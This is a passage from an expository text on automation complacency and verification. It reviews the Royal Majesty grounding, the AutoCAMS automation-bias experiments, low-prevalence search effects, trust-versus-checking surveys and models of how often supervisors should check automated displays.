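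The receiver did mark its data as invalid when it switched to dead reckoning. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marker, because its designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting. Each company had a workable way to signal a failure, but the two were incompatible. An officer could have tested the display every day of those three and a half years without discovering the incompatibility, unless they disconnected the antenna.

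### When everything on display is true

A summary can also mislead by omission, when every item in it is true but the important one is missing. The comparison panel in MOSAIC Viewer covers battery level, communication links and whether a robot is in an area worth sampling. It leaves out the robots' locations, processor loads and current activities. Bae and colleagues chose the three attributes that directly affect scheduling and explain most of the disagreements between robots. That choice is sensible, but the panel can miss the remaining disagreements. If robot 3 had the wrong location for robot 1, the panel could be blank and every value behind it could be correct.

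Checking the details doesn't help much with omissions, because the details usually cover the same topics as the summary. At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators judged the amount of cooling water from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. Because that level was high, they cut back the emergency water supply while the reactor was losing water through an open valve. Studying the pressurizer gauge more closely would not have shown them the water level in the vessel.

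Users sometimes cause a display to leave out information. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* reduced the range of his radar from 12 miles to 6 soon after he came on watch. The echoes on the screen were real, but the new range excluded Nantucket Island. Just before the ship grounded, the master switched on a second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw the island less than 10 miles away.

To catch an omission, a person has to decide what should be there before looking at the display. The master did this when he asked his officers whether they had seen the buoys marking the route to Boston. Company procedures also required officers to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark on time. The second officer never saw the next buoy, either by eye or on radar, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later testified that he had checked the GPS and the ship was on track,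 and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy.

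## How does checking change with experience, and does it catch errors?

A person who checks a summary against the underlying data catches an error only if they open the right data and notice the contradiction. The JPL trial could not test this because its panel never failed. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have run experiments in which an automated aid fails, usually after a long run of correct advice, and participants could open the readings that contradict it with a click. The software logged every click, so the psychologists could see how people's checking changed while the aid was right and whether checking helped once the aid was wrong.

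### The AutoCAMS task

The experiments use AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. The system regulates the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a part fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open. When that happens, a red warning light comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which a person or a machine has to keep the air within limits. If the order is wrong, the light stays red.

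Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave most participants an automated aid that displays a diagnosis as soon as the light comes on. This diagnosis is a very short summary display. The underlying tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each reading disappears after ten seconds.

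Operators also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon as fast as they can when it appears, about twice a minute. These side jobs matter because people may neglect their checks only when they have something else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

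Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could work out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis. Simple faults require two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest require two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changes something in the system and watches how it responds. Manzey's group call these steps "necessary". They call a reading "relevant" if it is useful for checking the diagnosis, whether or not the check depends on it. They then scored each check by what the operator had opened between the alarm and the first repair order:

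necessary score = necessary steps completed / necessary steps for that fault

relevant score = relevant readings opened / relevant readings for that fault.

Suppose a fault has three necessary readings and two that are useful but not necessary. An operator who opens all five scores 100% on both the relevant and necessary measures. If the operator later opens only the three necessary readings, the relevant score falls to 60% but the necessary score stays at 100%. A count of clicks would show a 40% drop in checking, although the operator still has all the evidence needed to expose a wrong diagnosis.

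Both scores record only that a reading was on the screen, not whether the operator took it in, and that difference turned out to be important.

### What two hours of correct advice did to checking

The first experiment had 56 engineering students, none of whom had used AutoCAMS before. They trained for four and a half hours, then came back on another day for five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout, and the other 42 had one in the second, third and fourth blocks. The aid came in three versions, each used by 14 students. The simplest gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student approved. The researchers warned all 42 that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

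Over the three blocks the students opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings, but their necessary score stayed at about 93.5%. Manzey and colleagues suggest this can be seen as an improvement, because the students had learned which readings settled the question and stopped opening the rest.

That is fair for AutoCAMS, where the students know all nine possible faults. In a real plant, nobody can list every fault in advance or be sure which readings are unnecessary. A reading that is redundant for every familiar fault may be the only sign of an unfamiliar one, much as the Loran-C on the *Royal Majesty* was redundant until the GPS antenna came loose.

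Students also skipped a larger share of the necessary checking steps when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the medium ones and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid fell furthest short. They usually opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions. They also reached the correct repair order in about 21 seconds, against about 28 seconds with the other two versions, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. Manzey's group point out that these students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and may have carried that habit over to their checks.

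### The first wrong diagnosis

At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid displayed a wrong one that the readings clearly contradicted. Even so, 18 of the 42 students ordered the repair that diagnosis called for. The error rate was 43% with the simplest aid, 50% with the one that listed actions and 36% with the most automated, but the differences were not statistically significant.

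With only 14 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder that did find a difference. Pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail, and wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended a response than when it only described the icing.

The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. The students who had used the aid could still diagnose faults without it. When the researchers took it away for the last block, these students were about as accurate as they had been in the first block, and faster.

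Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, made a similar comparison directly in another process-control simulation. After several trials of perfect advice, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People given wrong advice first have to discover that they need a better answer, which is already obvious to people given none.

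Of the 18 students in the Berlin experiment who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong, so skipped checks don't explain most of the errors. The other seven had left out at least one necessary step. On average, the students who followed the aid had not completed significantly fewer necessary steps than those who didn't.

These numbers put a limit on how well a complete check worked. Even if all 24 of the students who avoided the error had also completed every step, 35 people would have had all the evidence on their screens, and 11 of them would still have ordered the wrong repair. So

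chance of catching the error after a complete check ≤ 24/35 ≈ 69%.

If some of the 24 had caught the error with an incomplete check, the true figure would be lower. Making every student open every reading would therefore not have been enough.

The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each reading. They spent about the same time while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error spent considerably longer than before, and those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual.

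The students who caught the error had not been slower readers in the earlier blocks, so they probably slowed down because they had noticed something odd and wanted to study it. If so, the extra time doesn't explain why some students saw the conflict and others didn't, and it doesn't show that people would catch more errors by making themselves look for longer.

### Looking but not seeing

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) distinguishes three reasons a person may follow an automated aid's wrong diagnosis: they don't open all the necessary readings, they open them but decide to believe the aid anyway, or they open them without taking them in. A click log shows which checks were incomplete, but it can't distinguish a student who overruled the readings from one who never registered them.

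So the Berlin group added a recall test to a second experiment, in which 88 engineering students used the most automated aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped. The researchers then asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Eleven of the 88 had followed the wrong diagnosis:

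| What the log and the recall test showed | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened every necessary reading | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all and could report the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The flow had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, although both had been open, according to the log. The one student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for siding with the aid.

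Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's current mode but still made errors about the mode.

The recall test supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. But these students had just used an odd reading to reject the aid's diagnosis, so they were likely to remember it. Students who accepted the diagnosis had no such reason to remember. Some of the four may have seen the low flow and taken it for normal, or forgotten it within seconds and assumed what the diagnosis implied. In any of these cases,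 the right evidence was on the screen and had no effect on the decision. It is hard to judge from four people how often each case happens.

The first experiment had no recall test, so it is unclear how many of its 11 complete but unsuccessful checks were inattentive. Manzey and colleagues think the students probably did not deliberately overrule the gauges in most of these checks, partly because they spent no extra time on the contradictory readings. Someone weighing the aid against the gauges would probably have paused.

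Incomplete checks played a larger part in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). The 23 students opened, on average, only 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. Of these students, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, and four in five of those who did had not checked fully.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
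|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 43% of 42 | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 12.5% of 88 | 45% |

In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier, correct diagnoses, while those who followed it had opened 49%. This is compatible with the later result that the completeness of a check made no significant difference. Careful checkers have a large advantage when some people open half the readings and others open nearly all of them. But when nearly everyone opens more than 90%, they differ little in what they open, and the remaining errors depend more on whether they take in what they see.

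### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

The second experiment tested whether people are more likely to miss an error after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, as they should be if each correct diagnosis makes them a little less careful. It also tested whether an earlier wrong diagnosis makes people more careful. All 88 students received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. For half of them, the session also began with a wrong diagnosis. The table gives the number of students in each group of 22 who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

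| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 | 3 |
| Early failure | 0 | 2 |

Nine of 44 students (about 20%) followed the wrong diagnosis when there was no early failure, compared with 2 of 44 (4.5%) when there was one. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one fewer student in the first group and one more in the second had followed the wrong diagnosis.

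Six of the 44 students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses made the error, as did five of the 44 who had seen 20, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had expected errors to rise with a longer run of correct advice. Among students with no early failure, three fewer made the error after the longer run, but that difference is too small to mean much.

The completeness of the checks didn't decline either. Manzey and colleagues measured the share of necessary readings that students opened while the aid was right, in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% and the others 92.0%, so those without an early failure skipped about three times as many. Neither figure changed significantly over two hours.

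Between blocks, students rated how much they trusted the aid on a ten-point scale. The researchers hid this question among 17 others to make its purpose less obvious. Ratings fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students kept checking almost everything even as their trust returned. Manzey and colleagues explain the ratings by two opposing feedback loops, and say the one triggered by failures is much stronger.

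This is direct evidence that trust and checking can change independently. If the researchers had inferred trust from clicks, as Bae and colleagues did at JPL, they would have missed the recovery in trust. The early failure seems to have given the students a habit of checking that continued after the doubt that caused it had faded.

All 88 students had heard before they started that the aid could be wrong, so a warning evidently has less effect than experiencing a failure firsthand.

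### Errors with no alarm

A wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS comes with a red light, so the operator at least knows that something needs attention. A silent error comes with no warning, so people catch it only if they look at the data when nothing seems wrong.

Bahner and colleagues also tested this, using an aid that correctly reported the first nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. All the students knew that the aid could miss a fault, but only half had experienced this during training, twice each. Those with experience clicked on the readings more often when no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute versus 14. Only 18% of them failed to notice the unreported fault before the cabin reached a critical state, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

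Three faults later, the aid missed another. By then, all the students had experienced a silent failure, and the gap between the groups had almost disappeared, with 18% of one group and 22% of the other failing to notice the fault.

The evidence that more clicking leads to more detection is less clear for individual students than in those averages. Students who noticed the first unreported fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it, though a sample of 23 may have been too small to show a real difference. When someone looks, and at which reading, may also matter more than how many readings they open per minute.

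The extra vigilance did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Students who had experienced silent failures checked the diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did, and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high functional specificity. They had learned that the alarm could fail, but seem to have judged the diagnoses separately. This was reasonable, since the diagnoses had always been right until then, but it left them unprepared for a wrong one.

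The reliability of an automated system may also affect how closely people monitor it. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as evidence that complacency arises particularly when reliability is both high and consistent. When reliability varies, people get regular reminders that the system can fail. The Berlin aids were always right until they failed, so most students had no reminder beyond the researchers' warning.

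### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at a reading, while a click log shows only that they opened it. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 73 people as they supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of the participants correctly identified the miss, and 67% identified the false alarm.

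People who detected the errors had looked at the central feed for longer and had returned to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also moved their eyes in a more complex pattern during the two minutes centred on it. But half of those two minutes came after the error began, so part of the difference may be a result of noticing it, because a person who suspects a false alarm will look around for other evidence. The longer reading times in AutoCAMS are difficult to interpret for the same reason. To find out whether a way of looking helps people catch errors, researchers would need to measure it before the error appears.

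Sibley and colleagues also found that trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. To someone who missed both failures, the automation appeared to have worked perfectly for 40 minutes. People can only adjust their trust to the errors they know about, so their trust in a display can rise even when it fails silently.

Showing people the underlying data all the time, so that nobody has to click, may not solve the problem. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that suggests this. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they also watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The gauges and map were always on the screen, and Skitka told the students with the aid that these instruments were always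 accurate but the aid was not.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, whereas students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. By that measure they trusted it too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions even though accurate instruments were in front of them. This may be partly because the joystick task needed constant attention and the gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, which left little time for a second look. Many students may also never have looked at the instruments. Skitka recorded button presses, not eye movements, so the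 study cannot rule this out.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. The aid's help with the many events it handled correctly outweighed the errors it caused. That balance would be different if one of the six wrong instructions could have crashed the aircraft.

### Whether the clicks, their breadth or the attention fades

At JPL, the number of people checking with the toggle fell from eight to zero over three scenarios, while the Berlin students using AutoCAMS were still opening more than 90% of the necessary readings after two hours. The students had orders to check every diagnosis, and a red light signalled when to do so. If they ordered a wrong repair, the light stayed red. The toggle was optional for the JPL roboticists, nothing prompted them to use it, and skipping it caused no harm.

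Recent work also suggests that how much people check depends on whether they have to. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, asked people to judge the movements of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both, but still performed better than in trials without the aid. The experiment was about gathering evidence for a decision, not about catching an aid's mistakes, so it supports this point only indirectly.

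The best evidence from AutoCAMS that checking declined is that students checked less broadly over time, gradually ceasing to open readings that were useful but not necessary. This makes the JPL result harder to interpret, because some of the roboticists may have stopped using the toggle for the same reason.

In the first experiment, 11 students opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis, which shows that people can check the details without noticing an error. It doesn't show that their attention had faded with experience. If attention declined with each correct diagnosis, 20 of them should have led to more errors than 5, but they didn't. While the aid was right, the students who would later miss the error also spent as long on each reading as everyone else.

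The decline could have happened before the first measured block, because the aid was also right throughout the practice trials and some students may have stopped reading closely by then. Or it could take much longer than an afternoon. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real workplaces these effects usually develop over months and years. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

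A supervisor can learn little from a click log about whether operators are still checking. If the JPL researchers had made the toggle compulsory, all 12 participants would have pressed it in every scenario, but some might have accepted a contradictory value without noticing. To find out who had, they would have had to stop the session and ask participants what they had just seen.

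## Why do people stop checking?

At JPL, the number of people who tested the panel with the toggle fell from eight to none in three scenarios. At least five things could explain the drop. Users may have learned to read the display, come to trust it, or found that they could skip a check without consequences. Other work may have taken their attention. Or they may have stopped expecting to find anything, because mismatches are rare. What would get users to check again depends on which explanation is right.

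### Learning to read the display

People may stop checking because they have found out what they wanted to know. For example, a newcomer to MOSAIC Viewer may press the toggle just to learn what a blank cell means, and needs to do so only once.

The best evidence comes from the AutoCAMS students, who gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but could not settle a diagnosis, and kept opening the ones that could. If they had become careless, they would probably have dropped some of both kinds.

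If operators stop checking because they have learned what the display means, they should start again when it changes. For example, if JPL added the robots' locations to the panel, operators should open the details again, mostly to check locations, even if the software had never made a mistake. They would learn nothing new about what a blank cell means from a mistake in the battery comparison, so if they started checking again after one, there would have to be another explanation.

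Bae and colleagues counted people who used the toggle to validate the panel, which is more than looking up what a blank means. But the software follows a fixed rule, so people who validate it are also learning, and after a few varied cases they learn little more by pressing the toggle again.

### Confirmed expectations and the two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues designed their second AutoCAMS experiment around two feedback loops. In one, each piece of correct advice from the aid raises the user's trust a little, and the user puts less effort into cross-checking. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad follows, which encourages the user to make even less effort. In the other, a failure lowers trust and makes the user check more.

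The researchers expected failures to affect trust much more than successes, and the students' trust ratings supported this. Among students who saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped slightly below its starting level after one wrong diagnosis. Students who had already seen a failure lost less trust after the next one.

A simple rule shows how the two loops interact. Put trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that a failure cuts it from 0.8 to 0.5, while each success closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1. After n successes, trust is

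T = 1 − 0.5 × 0.95<sup>n</sup>,

which returns to 0.8 after 18 successes, close to the 20 or so that the students needed. An aid that failed about once in 20 uses would keep pulling trust back to roughly where it began. An aid that failed once in 200 would let trust climb almost to 1 between failures. If checking depends on trust, people would then check least when a very dependable aid was about to make one of its rare errors.

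The failure loop starts only if the user notices the failure, which many people in Sibley's eye-tracking study did not.

This account predicts that a person's checking will fall as their trust grows, jump after a failure, and fall again as trust recovers.

### Learned carelessness

Users can also stop checking without trusting the aid any more than before. They learn that checking takes effort and that skipping it has never done any harm. Manzey's group compare this success loop to "learned carelessness", a concept they take from Luedtke and Moebus.

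People easily learn to stop checking because skipped checks seldom cause trouble. If one summary in 100 is wrong, a person who skips 50 checks in a row has a 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 61% chance of missing no errors. Even when they miss one, it may cause no visible harm, or the harm may appear weeks later on somebody else's shift.

There is good evidence that effort discourages checking, since the AutoCAMS students skipped more of the necessary steps when a check was laborious. The evidence that people learn to be careless is weaker. The students' necessary checks did not decline significantly over two hours, though that may be too short for the habit to form.

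Researchers could distinguish carelessness from trust by changing the consequences of skipping a check while leaving the aid the same. For example, a supervisor could review one decision in ten and send back any that the operator had made without checking. The aid's record would be the same, so trust in it should not change, but an operator who had learned that skipping had no consequences would have to learn that it now does.

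### Competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes complacency, and most automation bias, to how people allocate attention. In their model, the system's reliability, the person's disposition and the demands of the situation together determine how inclined someone is to complacency. People who are strongly inclined to it shift their attention from the automated task to other tasks. Nothing looks wrong while the automation works, but when it fails, they haven't taken in the information they need to notice. The inclination grows stronger the longer the system runs without incident, and weakens after a failure.

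In a classic 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who had to do two other tasks by hand missed many failures of an automated monitoring system, whereas people whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all of them. If competing work is why people stop checking, operators should check less when that work increases and more when it eases, even if the display has been right the whole time.

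In a 2017 review of 40 studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera questioned whether automation bias requires multitasking. They found the bias among people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis rather than a monitoring job, where the aid's answer was complicated to verify. They suggest that the bias depends on mental load, which both a second task and a difficult check increase.

An experiment on prescribing software fits neither version well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software raised no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected these errors. Interruptions only weakly test the attention account, though, because they take people away from a task briefly rather than dividing their attention throughout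 it.

The JPL participants had no separate task except thinking aloud, but they still stopped using the toggle. Competition between tasks could explain this only if using the toggle competed with their main task of working out what the robots were doing.

### Rare targets

Users who check a summary against the underlying details are looking for mismatches, and a good summary produces few. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with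 probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and the effect has been hard to reduce.

People might miss rare targets because they see them less well, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person needs before answering "present". If H is the share of targets that someone reports, and F is the share of empty displays on which they wrongly report one, then

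d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. Someone who reports 90% of targets and gives false alarms on 10% of empty displays has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If c rises to 0.8 while d′ stays the same, that person reports only 68% of targets and gives false alarms on 2% of empty displays. Misses have more than tripled, although the person can tell targets from non-targets as well as before.

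*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets were rare (1–30% of displays) with one in which they were common (40–60%). When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

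The shift was greater when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that in a rare-target search, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of answering "absent". Someone who opens the readings behind a dependable summary gets similar feedback each time the values match.

Mind wandering may be responsible for many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of displays for some participants and on 50% for the rest. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, the rarity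 of the targets did little to improve predictions of misses once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

Dewis and colleagues nevertheless think that rarity has some direct effect, and their response times support this. People answered "absent" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds had wandered, so mind wandering can't explain the faster answers. Caruso's group describe a theory that could explain them, in which a "quitting threshold" determines how long people search before they give up. When targets are rare, people may give up sooner.

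None of these letter searches involved an automated aid, so people can miss rare targets without having an aid to trust. The experiments can help explain why someone opens the readings and overlooks a mismatch, and perhaps why checks get shorter. But they showed people a display on every trial, so they don't test whether people stop opening the readings. If rarity causes people to overlook mismatches, they should miss a larger share as mismatches become rarer, even when a procedure forces them to open every reading. The AutoCAMS students made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, though such short runs may not be a fair test.

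### Whether trust is the cause

Many researchers think trust governs how people use automation. *How Can I Trust You?*, a paper on automated driving, describes a loop in which a driver's view of the system's performance affects their trust, which affects how much they rely on the system. A driver who trusts the system will probably keep it switched on and monitor the driving less.

In the AutoCAMS experiment, checking did not fall as trust rose. It stayed high among students who saw an early failure, even as their trust recovered, and held steady among those who saw no early failure, although their trust rose too. The students who saw an early failure never trusted the aid quite as much as the others did, and they also checked more. Trust may therefore help explain the difference between the groups, but not the steady checking within each.

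Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that behaviour can change when trust does not. Their participants identified colours using an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. They depended on the aid more as its reliability rose and less as it fell, but trust did not differ between the two groups.

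Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users from technology-oriented online communities. More than half were aged 18 to 24, 70% were students, and two-thirds used a chatbot daily. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, including "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it".

About 37% of participants agreed that they generally trusted the answers, and 67% agreed that they double-checked. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), but it should be negative if people who trust more check less. Some participants described doing both, including one who usually trusted the chatbot but always checked its output. Pyae concludes that checking can be a routine, like proofreading, that people keep up whether or not they have doubts.

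Five participants gave the same answer to all ten scaled statements, which suggests that they weren't reading them. Without these five, the correlation between trust and checking was −0.12, with an interval of −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae treats the finding as unchanged because the interval still includes zero. But a person who ticks "5" for everything reports both high trust and frequent checking, which pushes the correlation upwards. Therefore, −0.12 is probably the better estimate, and a modest link between the two remains possible.

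Researchers who hold that trust governs reliance can also reply that single survey questions are noisy, and that noise hides correlations. The usual correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If each question had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of −0.12 would correspond to a true correlation of −0.20. The survey also asked about trust in general, but a student may trust a chatbot to rephrase an email and not to do calculus. It relied on people to report their own checking, which they may exaggerate because checking sounds responsible.

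A comparison between people may also miss an effect within each person. Doubt may lead someone to check, but if the checks keep confirming the summary, that person's trust will rise. These two effects could cancel out across a sample. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and record which details they open.

These objections make it reasonable to keep trust as one influence on checking. Lee and See never claimed that it was the only one.

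### Which explanation fits which check

Learning best explains the fall in clicks on the JPL toggle. Users could learn how the comparison worked from a few presses, and each press took so little effort that avoiding it was a weak reason to stop. Trust may also have grown, but it isn't needed to explain the fall. Learning is also consistent with the slower decline in the use of task highlighting, since the schedule differed between scenarios.

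Checking a diagnosis is different because each fault needs a new answer. Learning can explain why the AutoCAMS students dropped redundant readings, but not why some skipped necessary steps, which the effort of checking explains better.

When no alarm prompts a check, operators have to remember to look, and other work can easily make them forget. Competing tasks are therefore a likely reason people check less over time. Experiencing a silent failure seems to help counter this decline, as it did for the students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

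Saving clicks can't explain why someone opens the right readings and still misses the error. Mind wandering and the rarity of errors are better candidates, and either could explain why some AutoCAMS students had the contradictory readings open but could not report them. Manzey and colleagues asked those students what the readings had shown, but not whether their minds had wandered.

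## When is it reasonable to stop checking?

Knowing why people stop checking doesn't settle whether they were wrong to stop. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should not call an operator complacent until they have worked out how often an ideal operator would check and shown that the real one checked less often.

### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Researchers had often inferred complacency from missed failures. Moray and Inagaki replied that even an ideal operator misses some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. Suppose the best policy is to open the readings behind one summary in ten. An operator who follows it perfectly will still leave nine out of ten wrong summaries unchecked. An investigator who knows only that the operator missed an error can't tell whether the operator was careless or following the best policy.

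They also objected that the word implies blame. *Complacency*, an article about accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing it. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they were growing complacent. These results depend on the model's penalties, and with different ones the best strategy could depend heavily on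 the automation's reliability.

Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin laboratory instead chose a task with a clear standard for verification. A student who accepted an AutoCAMS diagnosis without opening the necessary readings had not verified it, so the researchers could identify incomplete checks without knowing the ideal rate of checking. This worked because they had told the students to check every diagnosis, but it does not show whether every diagnosis was worth checking.

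Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper is summarized by Aerossurance, would drop the word and ask how the person saw the risk. Some people don't notice a risk, and they may have misjudged the probability of an error. Others notice the risk and accept it, and they may have the probability right but think the consequences are tolerable. An investigator can dispute that judgment only by looking at how bad the consequences would be.

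### Early models of how often to look

Engineers had been calculating ideal checking rates since the 1960s, when John Senders studied how people watch dials. He started from the sampling theorem in communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal has a frequency of W cycles per second, an observer who looks 2W times a second can reconstruct the whole signal. For a pointer with a W of 0.32, the observer would need to look about every 1.6 seconds.

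*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts Senders's experiments on how often people look at dials. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, where W is the bandwidth of the dial's signal in hertz. This was close to the sampling theorem's prediction of 2W. In later experiments with six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. In those experiments, people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem required, and at the fastest about half as often.

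Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and got similar results. They also recorded the pointers in sync with the students' eye movements, which Senders could not do. Whether a student looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. The students were therefore not following a fixed timetable, and an average rate of looking is a poor measure of whether they looked at the right moments.

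Thomas Sheridan added a cost for each look. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, explains that with this cost, if a supervisor can predict a process for a while after each observation, there is a best interval between observations. People can therefore check too much as well as too little. In an experiment of this kind, *Supervisory sampling and control*, people who had to predict a randomly varying signal tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best.

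These models assume that the supervisor already knows how the process behaves. Someone using a new summary display doesn't know how often it is wrong and has to learn this by checking.

### What a run of clean checks proves

Suppose each summary has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, and a check always reveals an error. The probability that n checks in a row find nothing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p were high, a long clean run would be unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

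(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

| Clean checks in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For long runs the bound is close to 3/n. It is the highest error rate that the checks have not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower.

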